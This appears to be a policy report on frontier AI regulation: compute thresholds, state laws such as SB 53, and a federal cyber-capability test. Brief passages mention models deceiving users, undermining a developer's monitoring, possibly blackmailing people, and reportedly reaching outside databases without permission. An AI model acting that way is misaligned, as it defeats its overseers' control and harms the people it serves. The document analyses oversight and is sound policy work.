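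Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence yet against a compute threshold of 10^26. Earlier examples mostly showed small models catching up with older large ones, so defenders of compute thresholds could reply that new abilities would still appear first in the largest models. But some of Anthropic's models were at the frontier. Anthropic has argued since June for a lower threshold, so the disclosure helps its case, though a lower threshold would also put more of its own models under regulation.

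The link between training compute and capability also seems to have loosened within pre-training. In 2025 Caputo cited reports that leading developers were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, perhaps because they were running out of good text. But 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's pre-trained models improved unusually quickly at predicting text in 2026. If most of them were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, better methods and data probably explain much of the improvement.

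Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. It is less clear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate training data with other models or to train any larger teacher model.

Anthropic did not disclose each model's total. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, having used more than 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, had given a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5. After the disclosure, Nesov roughly halved an estimate of the computing power behind Anthropic's smaller Opus 4 models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the models that *Our World in Data*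 tracks have no estimate (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*).

One training run also uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, half of the $8.9 billion would have paid for more than 60 such runs. Part of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

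### Forecasts of how many models will cross each line

A fixed compute threshold may also cover more and more models that pose little risk. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It projects how much compute developers will use for training and divides this among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in past years.

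Epoch AI uses a similar method with several scenarios for future growth. It accounts for how fast chips improve, how long training runs last and how developers divide compute among models. It projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Its counts probably leave out some models above the thresholds, since developers say less about models that are no longer at the frontier.

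By 2028 the EU unit that evaluates these models, which had 36 staff in mid-2026, could have between three and nine models above the compute threshold for every employee. Many of these models will be unremarkable by then. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it will remain above the current threshold however many smaller models overtake it. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, or providers persuade it that their models pose no systemic risk, it will have to supervise many old or mediocre models while some better ones fall below the threshold.

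Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt these forecasts, at least for the 10^26 threshold. The forecasts assume that developers will keep putting a similar share of their compute into very large runs. If developers shift compute to experiments or to running existing models, fewer models than expected will exceed that threshold. Without published totals, only the companies and perhaps a few regulators can check how accurate the forecasts have been so far.

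### Disputes over what to count

Counting rules can determine whether a model near a compute threshold falls above or below it. California's law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Pistillo and Villalobos found that President Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

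The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but the Biden order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, although Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Developers now also use models to filter text, add missing steps to worked examples and build whole practice environments for reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to separate training from preparing the training materials.

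Developers also train "reward models", which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A better reward model can make the final model much more capable, but Epoch AI says that current rules don't count the compute used to build the reward model.

A similar question is whether failed runs count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10^25 operations because of a mistake, then trains a model with another 6 × 10^25. The EU's threshold applies to the computation used for a model's own training, so the abandoned run probably doesn't count, even though the developer learned something from it. Counting it would treat research as training, but excluding it gives developers a reason to describe useful preparation as a failed run.

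Some developers keep training a model after its release. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this, releasing improved versions along the way. If a model starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and its developer adds 10^25 every three months, it will cross 10^26 in the third quarter after release. The developer would then acquire new duties while customers were already using the model, even if its abilities did not change that week.

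The amount of work in an operation also depends on how many bits its numbers use. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations each second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The American export rules adjust for this, but the training compute thresholds do not. A developer could therefore cross a threshold with less hardware by switching to 8-bit numbers, or stay below it by keeping more of the work in 16 bits.

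### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust a model's training compute total for techniques that save compute. They suggest that the United States count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because performance improves measurably at about that point. For a model that learned from another model, they suggest multiplying the total by up to ten. A model trained this way with 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as 2 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold.

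They make a similar proposal for "model expansion", in which a developer trains a small model, adds parameters and continues training. This saves 20 to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would count as slightly more than 4 × 10^25.

Correcting for these techniques is better than ignoring them, but no single multiplier suits every model. A poor distillation, for example, may save almost no compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes. A developer whose model is near the compute threshold would have good reason to dispute the figure.

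Pistillo and Villalobos want legal thresholds to take inference compute into account, while Caputo suggests monitoring it along with data and new algorithms. Caputo doubts that the EU could do this under the existing text, because regulators would have to stretch the phrase about compute used for training "quite far". Inference compute is also difficult to count in practice because each customer decides how long to run the model, whereas a developer knows its training total before release. Regulators could more easily ask how much inference compute the developer offers to customers or uses for its own research.

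Legislators could also lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 by October 2026 to keep covering equally capable models. That much compute cost around $300,000 at 2024 prices, so the law would apply to universities and many small companies. The former White House adviser David Sacks has already objected that a threshold of 10^25 could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

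A compute threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. A regulator could manage that number, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, even while smaller models became more capable.

These repairs have very different effects on a small distilled model that anyone can download. Suppose a developer trains such a model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of a larger model's output, which takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. The table shows whether each repair would cover the model at the end of 2026.

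| Repair | Result | Covers the small model? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a distilled model's total by ten | 7 × 10^24 | No, it stays below both 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Add all of the teacher's training compute | The teacher's total plus the student's | Yes, if the teacher was above the line and its total is known |
| Count inference compute | Depends on each user | Probably not, since the developer cannot see how people run their copies |
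| Lower the 10^26 line sixfold a year from 2023 | About 5 × 10^23 | Yes, along with a great many harmless models |
| Set the line at a tenth of the largest run | Probably 10^25 or higher | No |
| Add a test of capability | Depends on the test | Yes, if someone tests the model before its release |

Adding the teacher model's compute to the student's looks best when a company distils its own frontier model, because it knows both totals. A developer who distils another company's model may not know how much compute the teacher took. Counting all of the teacher's compute could also cover a hobbyist who trained a poor model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. Legislators could cover only models that have both a link to a frontier model and a minimum level of ability, but someone would then have to test the small model.

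Using several criteria together would address more of these problems than compute alone. Epoch AI recommends combining compute with tests of the model, and considering rules on applications or organisations. The European Commission can designate models below the 10^25 threshold, so it could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 if it had enough evidence and acted in time. For an openly published model, the Commission would have to act before anyone downloaded it.

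### What remains of the case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter and recommended adding other measures to it. Epoch AI still thinks compute is useful for this purpose, partly because new capabilities will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most.

That is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold among other triggers, but a weaker one for relying on 10^26 alone. If a first filter leaves out a dangerous model, the regulator may never examine it, and Anthropic's disclosure indicates that a threshold of 10^26 can leave out some of the most capable models available. A threshold of 10^25 would leave out fewer, though Anthropic has not published enough to show how many Claude models it would cover.

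Compute may also be more informative about a company than about a single model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length and the compute used for AI both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, so if growth in compute slows, progress slows in proportion. The model assumes that software cannot improve rapidly without more compute, and does not test this. If the assumption holds, a company's total computing power is a good guide to its future abilities, even when each of its training runs is small.

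According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute between serving customers, safety work and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. The disclosures would reveal a large research programme even if none of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a developer could not hide compute by splitting one training run into several smaller ones.

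### Agreements that rely on watching data centres

Some proposed international agreements would slow AI development by having inspectors monitor large clusters of chips. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, which would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough for someone to use them dangerously. If frontier models need much less compute than people thought, someone may soon be able to do that on clusters too small for the inspectors to watch.

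About 8,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of full speed can perform 10^26 operations in a year. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they need around 12 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a government that is looking. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, then after two years the same result would take about 220 chips and a third of a megawatt, and the project could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Publishing the algorithms would make a secret project easier, because it would not need to run the thousands of experiments that produced them.

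Nesov is less pessimistic and says the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching its successors would take more. If many of the new methods work well only in very large runs, as Davidson describes, a secret project with 220 chips would also fall short of the sixfold estimate. A project to automate research would need chips to run many copies of its model as well as to train it.

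Inspectors enforcing an agreement would have to monitor more than the best-known companies. The leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The agreement could require inspectors to monitor progressively smaller clusters each year, but the number of sites would grow quickly and most would be used for ordinary commercial work. It could instead restrict the publication of the most useful algorithms, but that would mean policing research as well as hardware.

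## Laws aimed at large developers, 2025 and 2026

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but it is still fairly easy to name the companies that build the most capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States has five to ten of them. In July 2025 they proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to those companies, whatever models they train, partly because some risks don't come from any particular model.

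### Risks that a rule on models misses

Rules about how developers test and release models do not cover some failures within the company. A developer might discover a much more efficient way to train models and store the method carelessly. A foreign government that steals the method may soon have powerful models of its own, without stealing any of the developer's models. A new employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage.

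Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent, able to carry out long tasks by itself, but it has never learned anything dangerous about biology. The other is much weaker but has that dangerous knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but someone using both could do serious harm. A company might also use a powerful model to trade on the financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software around the model.

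Rules on uses don't help much here either. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers are unlikely to notice, can't correct it, and may themselves be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it makes little sense to regulate the users of a system that might blackmail them.

They also think use-based laws can be more burdensome than they look. Until March 2025, Texas was seriously considering HB 1709, which would have required an impact assessment for any AI system with a material effect on access to a job. An employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on a social network, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This is a good criticism of that bill, but legislators could fix the problem by covering only software that ranks or rejects applicants.

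American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, but it often regulates banks as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank. A pill that was safe when it left the factory normally stays safe whatever the manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A company that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people is in a similar position, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick the model. If the company also uses the model to guard its own network or build the next model, one fault can spread to everything else it does.

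The comparison works well for models that a company runs on its own servers, but much less well for models that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, better management at the company will not make the copies safer, just as it would not make pills already sold safer. A law on companies can still influence the decision to publish, but only if it applies before publication.

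### Choosing a threshold for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of general AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They treat the figure as an example and say legislators could count only spending on compute.

A spending threshold exempts start-ups, and it should need updating less often than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It also gives developers no reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, whereas a law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would let developers escape it by not testing.

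A law that regulates the company also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty to report on each new model can lead to disputes about which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between, whatever it called them.

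Research spending is also hard to count, because the same chips may serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and the company's accountants would decide how to divide the cost. Training compute raises similar disputes, but this one matters less because the leading companies are so far above the threshold. No plausible accounting would bring Anthropic's annual total below $1 billion, for example. A company might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the attempt would be obvious.

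Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had been more doubtful about thresholds based on the company in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. They compared thresholds based on features of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building a model (including its training compute), the model's measured performance, and its impact (such as its number of users). They considered general measures of company size a poor fit for AI, since a new company with few employees can build a frontier model. Among the measures of cost, they preferred training compute, but thought it would work best combined with other measures.

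The number of employees is a much worse proxy for frontier development than research spending, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. California's legislature combined training compute with revenue instead of adopting either measure.

### Three states with one template

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template.

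New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the March 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

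All three laws are hybrids of the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a sensible intermediate step. They use California's two thresholds, which are 10^26 operations for a "frontier developer" and $500 million in revenue for a "large frontier developer". Most of the extra duties on large developers concern how they run their companies.

Smaller frontier developers have few duties. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report giving their website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would break the law but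 not face a fine under it.

A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it makes sure its staff follow these procedures. The developer's transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them.

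| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
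| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Part of the Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same fines and dates for the signed law and its audits.

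New York has gone furthest in regulating AI developers like banks, and it put its Department of Financial Services in charge. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement identifying its main owners and contacts. The developers share the cost of the office that supervises them. That office can write detailed rules and consider new reporting duties, so New York can strengthen its requirements without passing another law. But a developer that fails to file owes only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

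The fines are low in all three states. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A company could be fined for several violations, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, but a large developer is unlikely to delay an important release to avoid a $1 million penalty.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. If an employee is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. In California, if an employee shows that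 reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These whistleblower protections suit a law that regulates companies, because an employee can report a careless security team or an ignored safety committee as easily as a dangerous model. But they cover only people whose job includes managing these risks. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

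### When a covered developer releases a smaller model

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply to a developer's *frontier models*, so they do not cover the company's best model if it is not a frontier model.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue trained model A with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025. A year later, it used better methods to train model B, which is more capable but took only 6 × 10^25 operations. Model B is not a frontier model, but the company is still a large frontier developer because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

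| Duty in SB 53 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model in the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report on release | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged but not required |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter has its own definitions, which refer to any general-purpose "foundation model", whatever its training compute. An employee is therefore protected when telling the attorney general that model B might help someone build a biological weapon, even though the company never had to assess that risk. The engrossed Illinois bill uses "frontier model" throughout, so an employee there would not have the same protection for the same report.

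The ban on misleading statements is also narrower for model B. SB 53 prohibits the developer from misleading the public about risks from its frontier models or about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as risk from a frontier model. A false claim that model B is harmless might therefore not break SB 53, although it could break other laws.

If the developer made model B by fine-tuning model A, model A's compute would count and model B would be above the threshold. If the developer instead trained model B from scratch on model A's answers, the text does not add model A's compute, so model B would stay below it.

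Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold, so the law did not require transparency reports for them or require the company's framework to cover them. Anthropic can do both voluntarily, but the legislature passed SB 53 partly because it thought voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

The legislature could fix this and keep the hybrid design. It could still use 10^26 operations, or $1 billion of research spending, to decide which companies the law covers, but apply the duties to every general-purpose model those companies build. It could exempt models clearly weaker than ones a company had already assessed, so that companies wouldn't have to report on every minor model. The legislature could consider this change when the Department of Technology delivers its first yearly review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027.

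### A model that stays inside the company

The three laws do better than most on the third test case, a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own AI research. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a frontier model "extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that the model will get around the developer's oversight, and the developer must follow the framework even if it never releases the model.

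Large developers must normally send the state summaries of internal risks every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree. The summaries are confidential, which is sensible where they describe security weaknesses, but outside researchers cannot check them as a result.

One kind of critical safety incident is especially relevant to internal research. If a frontier model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody was hurt. The duty does not apply if the model did this during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

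The other three kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 probably did not require a report of any of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026, unless somebody was physically hurt or one of them cost far more than it appeared to. That seems like a mistake in a law meant to give the government early warning.

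The duties on internal use also depend on revenue. An investor-funded laboratory that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations purely for its own research may have no revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not need a framework or have to send the state risk summaries. A developer that keeps its model to itself is more likely than others to have little revenue, so the revenue test exempts some of the companies for which these duties matter most.

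### The first year of SB 53

The first year provides little evidence on whether SB 53 has made developers more careful. They have published frameworks, but the legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already did so voluntarily. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The main change is that a large developer now breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework.

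An early dispute showed how hard SB 53 may be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 also applies only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

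SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer can be fined for omitting a specific precaution it promised but is hard to catch breaking a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The law partly offsets this by requiring a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so critics can at least see when a company weakens its promises. New York requires frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail", which may help if the Department of Financial Services insists on it.

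Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many critical safety incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Even then, a low number of reported incidents could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to report incidents, or that the definition of an incident was too narrow.

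In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and call it "a critical first step". Within a year of the law's passage, risks that had been hypothetical became real, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

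They also argue that the state's early decisions will shape its approach for years, including which companies it covers, how much detail it expects in a framework, and how it sorts incident reports by urgency. One of the contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the recommendations may well have some influence. Another has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI.

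### Companies below the thresholds

The revenue test is the easiest part of these laws to criticise, because the danger a company poses depends more on what it can build than on how much it sells. After a single training run above 10^26 operations, a retailer with $50 billion in revenue would become a large frontier developer, but a research laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no products would not.

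Revenue is simple to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Defenders of a revenue test can also reply that a company with customers has more money for compliance. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending would cover the laboratory and still exempt nearly all start-ups. New York's original test of compute costs would probably have covered the laboratory too, so the 2026 amendment made the law worse in this respect.

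A threshold based on revenue or spending would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, and say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a law on the largest companies might not be enough. They say they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. Strict rules on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

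They reply that the largest developers would still need special attention, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first and a regulator could learn from them before other companies caught up. This is reasonable, provided the government uses that time. California's legislature took a similar view, noting in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require another law.

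Laws on large developers do a little to address distillation. If a developer distils its own frontier model and publishes the result, most of SB 53's duties don't apply to the small model. But the developer's framework still covers the large model, including the security of its parameters before release. New York or California could also require the framework to explain how the developer stops customers from distilling the model, though neither does now.

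### Whether anyone checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". The campaign group notes that in 2025 alone, several companies warned that their models might help people create biological threats, and several found criminals using their models for cyberattacks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" because it aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles, including safety and accountability.

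AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that the main purpose of a transparency law, at least for now, is to help the public and the government learn how large the risks are.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests, since a law can be both a starting point and insufficient. It matters more whether the information developers publish is good enough to support stronger rules later. A developer writes its own framework, assesses its own models and summarises its own results. In California, it can also remove trade secrets and security details before publication. It must keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections of it.

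Illinois requires an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and not copy them.

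The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Such an audit would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor could have seen how the company interpreted its own framework and whether it had followed that interpretation consistently.

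The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which mostly requires the developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. A careless developer with an undemanding framework could therefore receive a clean report, while a developer with a more ambitious framework received a list of deviations. Developers also choose their own auditors and can replace them the next year, which gives auditors some reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but accountants have detailed standards to apply. Nobody has yet written equivalent standards for frontier AI, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

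### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Before any of these laws passed, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

In December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue the states. According to Alston & Bird, Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade a court that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. In 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's law on automated decisions, but that law's duties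 to prevent discrimination were very different from a duty to publish a safety framework.

The administration's main objection is that companies cannot comply with fifty different laws. The objection is reasonable for hiring software, where New York City, Colorado and California each have their own tests. It is weaker for frontier models, because California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks despite federal opposition, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the differences between states are growing, and a developer may soon have to report the same mistake to three states under two different deadlines.

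The states have also made it fairly easy for Congress to take over. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict as their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance only if the federal rule also required independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that Congress will copy SB 53 and stop the states from going further. That would give developers a single set of rules, but it would also fix the 10^26 threshold in federal law just as that threshold stops covering many of the best models.

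By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws. Some earlier federal proposals would have done so, but Transformer reported that month that none of the three main frontier AI bills would displace stricter state laws. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks them.

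## Capability tests and limits on the pace of development, 2026

Training compute and revenue are indirect ways to identify developers whose models might be dangerous. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to test models directly, by measuring how well they could attack computer systems. Such a test regulates a model according to its measured ability. By the end of the year developers and legislators were also proposing limits on how fast companies could build stronger models, which would regulate the research itself, whatever model it produced.

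### The classified test of cyber ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic says the model has found thousands of these flaws. It matters who gets such a model first, because it can help a hospital defend its systems or help a criminal attack them.

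Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, is meant to give defenders a head start. Under the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), officials develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining the term.

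A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. In an earlier draft, the period was up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

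This is better suited to the attack on the hospital than most of the laws in earlier sections, because it gives software companies a month or two to repair the flaws a model can find before criminals can use the same model to look for them. But a hospital with old equipment may take much longer to install the repairs.

A test of ability also works well for distilled models, because a small model that can break into networks could meet the definition no matter how little compute its developer used to train it. But the test measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

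### How voluntary the scheme is

The order describes the framework as voluntary and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing models. Rosen and O'Brien also describe the process as voluntary in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does.

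Both descriptions may be accurate. A developer can legally release its model without the test. But it may want to sell to the government, and WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) warns that developers may face pressure through government purchasing. Developers may also accept the NSA's offer to examine a model because few would want to explain a refusal after a serious attack.

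Informal pressure still differs from a licence. A company with no government customers can ignore it more easily, and a company that gives in has no formal refusal to challenge in court. The public also cannot tell whether a developer delayed a model because officials asked it to or because the model wasn't ready.

The White House has used a similar approach for safety more broadly. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, each will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They will put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to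 hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date.

The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an audit firm on 30 December, even if no one had yet examined a model. The accord could still produce useful audits much sooner than Illinois law, under which the first compulsory audits are not due until 2028.

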